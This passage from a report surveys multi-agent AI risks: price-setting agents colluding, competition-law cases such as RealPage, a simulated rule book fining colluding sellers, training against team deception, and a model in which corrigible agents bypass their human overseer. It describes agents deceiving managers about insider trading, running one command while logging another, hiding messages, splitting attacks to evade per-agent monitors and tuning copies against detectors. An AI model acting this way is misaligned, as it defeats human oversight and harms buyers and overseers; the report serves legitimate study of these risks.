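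Another objection is that competition disciplines AI-run firms as it does other firms, because a firm that wastes money or cheats its customers will lose business. This protects people as long as they are the customers. If most of a firm's sales go to other automated firms, competition pushes it to serve those firms instead. Competition also does little to protect things nobody has to pay for, such as clean air. Human-run firms have the same problem, and governments deal with it through laws they can still enforce.

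### When dependence becomes entrenchment

People have long depended on machines, and few city dwellers could feed themselves without lorries and electricity. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people must also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. The engineers who run a power grid can change it, but AI could replace those engineers.

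Dependence on automated suppliers becomes entrenchment when replacing them would take longer than people can manage without them. If a country has two months of food, its government can credibly threaten to shut down the suppliers if it can restore a human-run supply in one month, but not if it needs two years to retrain farmers, drivers and planners. The suppliers can become entrenched this way without resisting or wanting to stay in charge.

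OpenAI could stop all work on its research model after the July attack partly because no customers relied on it. A government would face a much harder decision about switching off the systems that ran its hospitals and food distribution.

Firms and governments may lose the ability to go back to human workers well before AI does most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon take, and companies to stop investing in human skills for the same reason. These decisions are sensible for each person and company, but together they make AI harder to replace and encourage more automation.

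Governments could require essential services to keep enough trained staff to run at a basic level without AI. This would cost money every year and have no visible benefit until an emergency, so a country under pressure from its rivals might be tempted to drop the requirement. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

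### Whether "cooperation" is the right word

The firms in the production web cooperate in the ordinary sense that they trade and both sides gain. They also coordinate, in that a firm might keep its human managers if its rivals kept theirs. But they are not colluding, because they compete as people meant them to.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, looks for the cause in the structure of the market. He would ask whether there are monopolies, unions or effective regulators before asking what any particular firm had done. Calling the process cooperation against humans suggests a shared aim that the agents don't have, and investigators who looked for secret messages might find none.

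Hammond and colleagues use the term "conflict" for agents that overfish a shared lake, and it fits better here. Each firm gains a little by reducing human oversight, and all of them contribute to a result that none of their owners wanted.

The process doesn't depend on deliberate cooperation, but cooperation could make it worse. Automated firms that all profit from weak regulation might lobby for it together, for example, and AI systems may be better than people at finding such opportunities. Rival governments' AI systems might also make a deal like the one described in AI 2027.

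Critch recommends two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers can give each agent a strong preference against harming or sidelining people, and institutions can reduce the competitive pressure that pushes people out. The second is roughly the opposite of the usual response to a cartel, where more competition tends to bring down the price its members have fixed. Here, more competition would give firms even more reason to remove human supervision, and rivals might have to agree with one another to keep it.

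## Competition law and a rule book tested on AI sellers

Although rivals might protect the public by agreeing to keep human supervision, they harm it by agreeing on prices, and most countries ban price agreements. Legislators wrote these bans for people, who usually have to talk before they can fix a price. AI sellers can keep prices high without talking, so there may be no agreement for the law to prohibit.

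### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements. The EU's Court of Justice has held that companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly cooperate instead of running the risks of competition, even if they never settle on a plan.

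A company that merely watches a rival's price and matches it breaks neither rule. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful, and EU law lets companies adapt to what their competitors do. One reason is that a remedy would be hard to write. A court can order two petrol stations to stop exchanging messages, but it can hardly order them to ignore the prices on each other's signs.

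Companies can still make an unlawful arrangement through software. In the Eturas case, which the Court of Justice decided in 2016, many Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its operator sent them a message announcing a 3 per cent cap on discounts and changed the software to match. The court held that an agency that knew of the message and did not distance itself from the cap could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, even if it had never spoken to the other agencies. This presumption relied on a message that people could read.

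In Anthropic's pricing game, agents agreed on price floors in a private channel, which would clearly be an offence if company directors did it. Companies are often liable for deals their employees make, and courts might treat agents the same way. However, the agents that kept prices high in the study by Fish and colleagues exchanged no messages, and the German petrol stations may only have matched one another's price cuts. As *Institutional AI* notes, legal scholars distinguish algorithms that people use to coordinate from algorithms that coordinate by themselves. Cartel law can deal with software that people use to carry out an agreement, but it can do little about programs that reach high prices on their own, even though customers pay just as much.

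### How RealPage set rents

RealPage is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued it under the Sherman Act, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the allegations and RealPage's settlement.

Two of RealPage's products drew confidential data from the programs landlords use to run their buildings. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage used such data to train models that predicted how likely people were to apply for a flat or renew a lease. The software then recommended rents to each landlord based on competitors' data as well as the landlord's own.

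A landlord can look up a rival's advertised rents, but signed leases also reveal discounts, and occupancy figures show how badly the rival needs tenants. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), a settlement with one of the landlords, treats both as competitively sensitive information.

The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords had made two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share and use sensitive data and the other to align their pricing by using the software as RealPage had designed it. Each landlord had signed its own contract with RealPage, but the government said they all knew what the software was for. RealPage and landlords described the software's effect as "a rising tide" lifting all ships. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software. The government separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such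 software, because rivals without similar data could not compete.

A shared software supplier may not be enough to support an antitrust claim. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court in 2025 rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade simply by each licensing the same pricing software. The claim was not based on pooled confidential data.

The effect of RealPage's software on rents is also disputed. According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led to the first lawsuits, prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. One landlord's increase doesn't establish the software's effect, because the landlord might have raised rents anyway.

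### What the settlement changes

The Justice Department filed the proposed settlement in November 2025, and RealPage agreed to follow its terms while the court considered them.

| Part of the business | What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software used competitors' private data | It may use only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
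| Training the models | RealPage used competitors' private data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Price limits | The software kept to a minimum rent but could exceed the maximum | It must be able to go as far below the minimum as above the maximum |
| Automatic acceptance | The feature helped to align rents | Each landlord must choose its own settings |
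| Meetings | Landlords discussed pricing strategies and private data | RealPage may not hold or assist such discussions |

Suppose the software's limits for a flat are $1,800 and $2,200. Under the alleged design, it would never recommend less than $1,800 but might recommend more than $2,200. Under the settlement, a landlord that lets the software go 5 per cent above the maximum, to $2,310, must also let it go 5 per cent below the minimum, to $1,710. The limits can no longer come from competitors' private data.

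The rules on training also allow RealPage's three existing models to distinguish between states but not cities, and bar new models trained on private data from distinguishing between places within the country. This makes it harder for a model to learn what landlords in one city are charging. For a new building without two years of records, RealPage may still use data from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area.

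A monitor will check compliance for three years and can inspect how RealPage uses data. The judgment would last seven years, but the government could end it after four. RealPage will pay no penalty to the federal government, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025).

The 12-month rule is stricter than older official guidance. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that, until 2023, US agencies considered shared data unlikely to cause concern if it was more than three months old and a third party had sufficiently anonymized it and combined it with other companies' data.

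Critics think the settlement leaves too much of the software in place. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) questions how the terms will stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level. It adds that the government itself alleged that the recommendations raise market rents even when landlords do not accept them. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

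Hepner's objection is stronger for AI sellers than for the older software. The Q-learning programs and the language models kept prices high using only posted prices and their own results, so a ban on pooling private data would not have changed their inputs. Such a ban may still help in rental housing, where discounts are often private and landlords without pooled data would find it harder to see whether a rival was undercutting them.

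The renters' own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 landlords ended in October 2026, when a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). States can still seek penalties, and Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* describes one such payment. In another case, a judge let four states and the District of Columbia pursue fines and court orders but not compensation for their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that other states dispute RealPage's argument that its federal settlement leaves them with nothing to sue over. Because these cases have mostly ended in settlements, they give little guidance on whether using the same software can by itself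 amount to an agreement.

### California and New York change the rules

Two states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, even if public, to influence a price. The law bars companies from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends.

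AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under the state's competition law. A complaint still has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter for AI sellers, because the reason for parallel prices could nearly always be innocent. But at trial the plaintiff still has to prove a conspiracy or coercion. The law would probably still not cover two shops whose separate agents match each other's prices, even if both agents ran on the same language model.

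New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents or lease information from several landlords, analysing it and recommending rents or other terms. A tenant's lawyer can therefore concentrate on what the software does rather than on what landlords said to one another. The law's reach will depend on what courts count as collecting, for example whether it includes a landlord's own AI agent reading neighbouring landlords' public listings and suggesting a rent, with no common supplier involved.

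### A rule book for AI sellers

Lawmakers could also penalise suspicious market outcomes whether or not the sellers had agreed to anything. *Institutional AI* tested this in January 2026 in a simulated Cournot market, where sellers choose quantities instead of prices and the price falls as they produce more.

Two agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products, and each firm could make a different one more cheaply than its rival. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history, kept notes and could not send messages. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues had found that language models in such a market tend to divide it, each taking the product it makes more cheaply.

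The figures from that earlier study show why. Each firm can make one of the two products for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity made. Under competition, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 46.7 units and the other firm makes about 26.7. The price is then about 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round across both products. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. A firm that broke the arrangement could earn another 200 that round by making 20 units of its rival's product, so the arrangement lasts only if each firm expects the other to respond.

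The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and a warning that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program automatically enforced a public set of rules with penalties.

The program detected violations without using AI. It looked for firms that changed their quantities together, firms whose quantities stayed unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product. A firm that raised suspicion first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and in the worst cases a suspension from the market. Firms could recover their standing by competing again, and every agent could see both firms' status.

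According to *Institutional AI*, penalties are enough to deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion,

where p is the chance that the program detects the collusion and penalises it, and S is the expected loss from the penalty. In the example above, collusion brings a firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent of its 1,800 profit costs 630, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine is at least 56 per cent. For a 75 per cent fine, a chance of 26 per cent is enough.

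### How the rule book performed

The researchers scored each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion, using two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. It is 0.5 when two firms split a product evenly and 1 when one firm has all of it. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across its products, divided by the average. The researchers compared both measures with their values under competition.

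In the example, concentration rises from about 0.54 under competition to 1 when the firms divide the market completely. This is an 86 per cent increase, and any increase above 80 per cent counts as severe.

The table shows the average score over 15 runs for each pair of agents.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
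| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with enforced rules. The ban seemed to help when Grok ran both firms, but GPT-5 Mini's collusion score rose. Pairing different models did not clearly reduce collusion.

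Over 90 runs, the enforcement program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but it suspended a firm only 12 times. It took some action in 81 of the runs. The rules therefore did not simply deter collusion from the start, and many agents paid fines before they changed course, if they changed at all.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers judged the program by the same two measures it penalised, concentration and specialisation. Agents under review even received notices telling them to diversify. An agent could improve its score by making a little more of its weaker product, without producing more overall or lowering prices. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but fines accounted for part of the fall. The published results do not show how much buyers saved.

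The researchers also chose the fines and thresholds after trial runs in the same kind of market, although they fixed them before the final comparison. They did not test larger markets, firms that could talk to each other, new firms entering the market, or agents that deliberately stayed just below the thresholds. They could calculate the competitive level of output exactly, but a real regulator would rarely know it.

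Still, the contrast with the written ban is informative, because agents in both conditions were told that dividing the market was wrong, but only one condition penalized them for it. A companion theory paper, also called *Institutional AI*, argues that capable agents may treat instructions as optional when these conflict with their goals, so the surrounding rules should make compliance the most rewarding choice. The drawback is that an agent that complies for the reward has no reason to continue where nobody enforces the rules.

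### Old remedies for agents that are easy to copy

Regulators have broken up human cartels for more than a century. Idowu and colleagues group regulators' methods into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and describe how each might apply to AI agents. Their comparison is mostly conceptual, but they point out that people can copy, alter or replace an agent at almost no cost, a difficulty the experiment avoided by keeping the same two firms throughout.

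**Sanctions** aim to make collusion unprofitable. For agents, they could include a lower training score, the loss of a communication tool or a ban from a marketplace. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learning programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion nearly disappeared when the penalty was large enough.

But after a marketplace bans "Model A", "Model A.1" may soon appear, with 1 per cent of the parameters changed. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. Escalating fines have the same weakness. If the firm in the earlier example could re-enter under a new name after each offence, it would never pay more than the lowest fine. Regulators can avoid this by penalising the company behind the agent, which is harder to replace. They then have to decide whether to blame the company that built the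 model, the one that adapted it or the one that ran the marketplace.

Leniency gives members of a cartel a reason to report one another. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of lorry makers €2.93 billion, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A marketplace could similarly protect the first agent to report a price-fixing arrangement. Banerjee has proposed guaranteeing the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then try to punish it. If sellers believe the guarantee, they race to cut prices, and the marketplace may never have to pay.

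Immunity for confessing has little value to an agent whose owner can erase its record by resetting it. Easily made copies of an agent could also take turns colluding and informing to collect the rewards. Some agents could not confess because they learned by trial and error to keep prices high and have no record of any arrangement.

**Monitoring** software should be easier than monitoring people, because a marketplace can record every message, price and tool use. Regulators already look for suspicious patterns in electricity markets and public contracts, and they could add random audits so that agents can't tell when they are being checked. But copies of one model may behave alike without coordinating, so a detector tuned to similar behaviour could flag innocent sellers. Copying also makes detectors easier to evade, because an owner could run thousands of copies against a simulated detector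 and keep the version that escaped it. Agents may also hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

Market design is meant to prevent collusion. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others before they can respond. In a container shipping case, the European Commission had companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to, because the announcements could serve as signals to competitors. A marketplace for AI agents could delay information about rivals, hide sellers' identities or bring in new sellers regularly.

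New sellers help only if they behave differently from the old ones, but a newcomer may be another copy of the same model. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Keppo and colleagues in which mixing algorithms reduced collusion among language models, but the mixed pairs in the Cournot market did no better than identical ones. Replacing sellers one at a time may also fail, because a newcomer can pick up a bad habit from the agent that stays, as in Cahyono's experiments. An operator that can easily replace agents should replace them all at once and clear their memories.

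**Governance** covers the procedures around a market. Bidders for public contracts may have to certify that they set their bids independently, and some agencies rotate their inspectors so none grows too close to an industry. For AI, Idowu and colleagues suggest independent audits, gradual deployment, regular changes of model, and a switch that lets people stop the agents. An audit covers the version examined, which the owner may alter the next day. Rotating inspectors achieves little if every inspector is an instance of the same model. Companies could tie approval to an exact version and repeat the tests after each change, but agents can adapt within hours, while official rules often take years.

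### Training agents to be honest with their overseers

Training could avoid part of this problem, because every copy of a model inherits what the model learned. In *When Agents Collude* (October 2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues presented a method for training teams of agents not to deceive. They tested it on simulated insider trading, in which agents managing a company's investments learn of a secret merger. The agents must decide whether to trade on the tip, then explain the decision to a manager and answer a direct question about what they knew.

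Onyame and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and wrote the report. Across seven open-weight models, single agents traded on the tip in 35 per cent of runs and teams in 68 per cent. Teams kept up a deception when questioned in 62 per cent of runs, twice as often as single agents. When the company's survival was at stake, the figure for teams was 87 per cent.

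The training method, called PACT, has two stages. A smaller model first learns from general examples of honest answers, none of them about insider trading, and becomes the teacher. The larger model studies honest examples too. It then writes answers of its own, and at each word, or part of a word, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible continuation. Training reduces the difference

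D = Σ s × log(s / t),

where s is the student's probability for a continuation, t is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all continuations. If the student gives a denial 80 per cent and an admission 20 per cent, while the teacher gives them 10 and 90, D is about 1.36. It falls to zero when the two models agree. Because the student works on answers it wrote itself, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually tends to make.

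| Measure | Before training | After honest examples only | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents that kept deceiving | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams that kept deceiving | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams that kept deceiving when the company's survival was at stake | 87% | 51% | 28% |

The models lost little general ability, falling by at most about 3 percentage points on any of three standard tests. PACT did not improve every result. In one test of a small Llama model, teams traded on the tip in 20 per cent of runs after PACT, compared with 15 per cent after learning from honest examples. An AI judge classified the behaviour, so some individual ratings may be wrong.

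These results are promising for dealing with teams that mislead their supervisors, but they provide little evidence about rival sellers. The three agents worked for the same company and were meant to cooperate. Two sellers can match each other's prices without lying to anybody, and an honest seller could report that it kept its price high to avoid a price war. Preventing this pricing would require training that targets it directly. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.8 suggests that training can affect how often a model joins a cartel, though the improvement did not carry over to the company's next model.

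Training also offers limited protection against owners who profit from collusion, because a model is as easy to alter as to copy. The models that Onyame and colleagues used are open-weight, so anyone who downloads them can retrain them. A company that lost money because its agent refused to keep prices high could try to train out that refusal, unless the law deterred it.

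## What the cases share and how they differ from the failure of one agent

Retraining a model changes how each copy of it behaves. How much this helps depends on how much of the harm comes from the agents themselves and how much comes from the way they affect one another. The table compares the cases on the four questions.

| Case | Who loses | How the agents coordinated | Would one agent have done it alone? | What ended it, or could |
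|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning programs that set prices | Buyers, including German drivers | By responding to posted prices, or not at all | No, high prices needed a rival that kept them too | A new rival or retraining, perhaps briefly |
| Language models as sellers | Simulated buyers | By messages in some markets, by watching prices in others | No | A seller that undercuts the rest |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | By more than 70,000 messages and files | It might have cheated, but probably not on this scale | People shut the agents out |
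| Models that prefer AI text or protect other models | Job applicants, and owners who rely on audits | Mostly not at all | Yes | New instructions weakened the preference for AI text |
| Reviewers that waive a check | Whoever relies on the check | By short messages and habit | Often, once it had the habit | A rule the reviewers could follow |
| Agents that settle a dispute over one program | Users whose agents gave in | By messages, then a truce or a tournament | No | A user who noticed could have the work redone |
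| The bargain in AI 2027 (a scenario) | Nearly everyone | By secret negotiation | Perhaps, if it could win alone | People's cooperation, while the systems still need it |
| The production web (a scenario) | Everyone, if the last steps happen | By trade and competition, without a shared plan | No, pressure from rivals drives it | Rules that bind all firms, if they come early enough |
| Sellers under a rule book | Simulated buyers | By watching each other's output | No | Automatic fines, but not a written ban |

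Messages between agents don't reliably show whether they are colluding. In several cases the agents exchanged no messages, and in the simulated hospital and office teams they often planned collusion that they never carried out.

The cases also differ in what drives the agents. A seller keeps its price high because it is rewarded for doing so, and a fine can change which price earns the most. Models that inflated another model's scores received no reward for it, so their owners can't fix the problem by removing one and must change the model or give the audit to someone else. The two reviewers fall in between, because they needed a reward to form their habit but didn't need one to continue it.

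The best evidence about causes comes from simulations, where researchers can force a price cut or erase a memory but nobody loses any money. Causes are harder to establish where the losses are real, as at the German petrol stations. The July incident is unusual because it had real victims and also left a detailed record of what the agents wrote as they worked.

People were able to stop or could still undo every arrangement that researchers have observed. Only the two scenarios describe one that becomes permanent.

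### What a group adds

An agent in a group has to respond to what the others do, and it may take instructions from them. It can also pick up abilities that its developer never tested, since it can copy methods it could never have invented. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on OpenAI's message board had developed a way to run one command while their records showed another. About 7 per cent of the agents in the study went on to use it, though the investigators found it used only in small tests.

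The number of agents also matters. Suppose an agent starts an unauthorised message board once in 10,000 runs. A developer that tested it 1,000 times would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the developer then ran 30,000 agents independently, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would start a board. This rare fault would have limited effects in a single agent, but in a group even one board may have wider effects because other agents can join it.

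### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Lightness does not compose, because a machine built from light parts may be heavy. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that safety, defined by what agents are able to do, does not compose either.

Spera describes an agent by its set of capabilities and adds rules for what capabilities make possible together. The closure of a set is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules again and again. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden results. The smallest counterexample has two capabilities, a and b, one forbidden result, f, and one rule:

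a and b together make f possible.

The closures are then

closure of {a} = {a}

closure of {b} = {b}

closure of {a, b} = {a, b, f}.

Two agents that are each safe alone can cause harm together if each has a capability the other lacks. For example, if one agent can read a company's customer records and the other can send files outside the company, together they can leak the records.

The failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every result followed from a single capability, one of the two agents could already have reached f alone. Rules with several prerequisites are common in ordinary work. Spera found one in 42.6 per cent of 900 records of AI systems using several tools. The records concern everyday tasks, so they do not show how often a combination of capabilities is dangerous.

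Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Security specialists have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into a harmful one, and Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. The hackers who used Claude for espionage also combined parts that looked harmless, giving separate instances different pieces of the work. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that followed one agent at a time failed against attacks split up this way.

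Despite the proof, an auditor who knew all the rules could check a group by pooling its members' capabilities and quickly computing the closure of the whole set. But nobody has a complete list of what capable agents can do together. The auditor also has to know who is in the group, and OpenAI thought its agents were working separately.

### Agents that accept correction until another agent acts

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible. The paper builds on a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off.

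Waiting has a benefit, because the person knows whether the action is harmful and can stop it. It also has a cost, because the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of the action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent prefers to wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An agent that is unsure of itself therefore waits, while one that is confident and distrusts the person's judgement does not.

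Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. With σ and β equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, so either would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm gets 40 per cent of the first campaign's value and 60 per cent of the second's. The table shows the value each agent expects for the firm, with agent 1's estimate first.

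| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 prefers launching to waiting whether agent 2 launches (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but it knows agent 1's beliefs and can work out that agent 1 will launch. Launching is then better for agent 2 as well (0.10 against 0.03), so both launch, bypassing the manager.

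Neither agent is hostile, and both want the firm to make money. But if one agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to fail. If the manager never made mistakes, neither agent could gain by launching first.

The decision depends on how much difference an agent's own campaign makes once the other is running. For agent 1, this is

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂),

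where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls to 0.16 and agent 1 no longer waits.

If the values of the campaigns simply added up, the difference would be u₁ whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of corrigible agents would then form a corrigible group. A small departure from additivity can break this result. For example, if running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.40 would value it at 0.55 once the other agent had launched, and would launch too.

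The agents in this model choose at the same time and cannot communicate. If they could, they might agree to wait for the manager, but they might also agree not to wait.

### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Experiments with language models have found something similar for ethical conduct. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with teams of agents running on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits, in a situation where a real company had got into trouble with a US regulator. The other two were to write a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

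The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the gap that the automated grader found.

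The ethical limits often got lost when a manager divided the work. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering the wider effects. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, a reviewer approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself. People wanted these agents to cooperate, so none of this is collusion.

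A group can also fail to use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and distributed the facts so that the ones known to all four favoured the wrong choice. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

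### Why copies fail together

Two agents differ only in the model they run on, the software around it and the text in front of them. Anthropic found that when all three are similar, agents tend to do the same thing even if they have a huge number of options. For example, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half wrote either a compiler or a program that simulates light. They ran into similar problems, although they could have shared what they learned.

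Adding reviewers helps less when they are similar, because they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one flaw in 1,000. If they are copies that overlook the same things, all three miss one flaw in ten, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

Anderson thinks that AI companies underestimate this danger. A model may have no lasting bad goal and still misbehave in certain circumstances, and a shared code repository or popular website could put many copies in those circumstances at once. Tests for a consistent hidden goal would not detect this. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent is currently easy to contain,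 though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

Agents can also become alike by following one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had groups of agents choose between two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and chose again. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

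P = ½ [1 + tanh(F × m)],

where m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's. F is the "majority force", which measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. If 60 per cent of the group favours the first option and F is 2, the next agent chooses it with a probability of 69 per cent, so the majority tends to grow.

Groups reach full agreement quickly when F is more than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. F usually falls as groups grow, which limits how many agents can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old, and more capable ones generally agreed in larger groups.

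In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo warns that conformity alone could lead aligned agents into a harmful arrangement. His experiment shows how agents might converge, but not that they would converge on something harmful. Neither option in the experiment was wrong, so the agents had no reason to resist the majority.

### When sameness helps collusion and when it wrecks it

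Copies can collude easily when the arrangement requires everyone to do the same thing. If one seller decides that keeping the price at 20 is best, its copies will probably decide the same.

But copies also face the same temptations at the same time, which is why Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a player that betrays alone gets 5. An agent that betrays its copy in the hope of getting 5 will get 1 if the copy does the same. An agent that took this into account would cooperate, but Anthropic's agents apparently failed to consider it.

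Copies may also struggle when members of a group need to do different things. Sellers that want to divide a market must each take a different part of it, and agents that all pick the same branch name might all pick the same product. Sellers with a private channel can use it to assign the parts. A visible difference between sellers can also settle who takes which part without any messages, as the difference in costs did in the market used to test the rule book. More varied sellers could therefore find it harder to match prices but easier to divide up customers.

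### Would well-aligned agents simply refuse?

A critic could accept all these results and still deny that groups pose a new problem. A harmful group needs members, and a sufficiently aligned agent would refuse to join or would report the others. On this view, developers should concentrate on aligning each agent, and safe groups would follow.

Some of the evidence supports this. When Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. They found no consistent gap for two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly even alone. In the July incident, many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, so they knew enough to refuse. The number of agents could even have helped, because if one in 1,000 had been disposed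 to report the group, and each had decided independently, the chance of at least one report from 1,200 agents would have been about 70 per cent.

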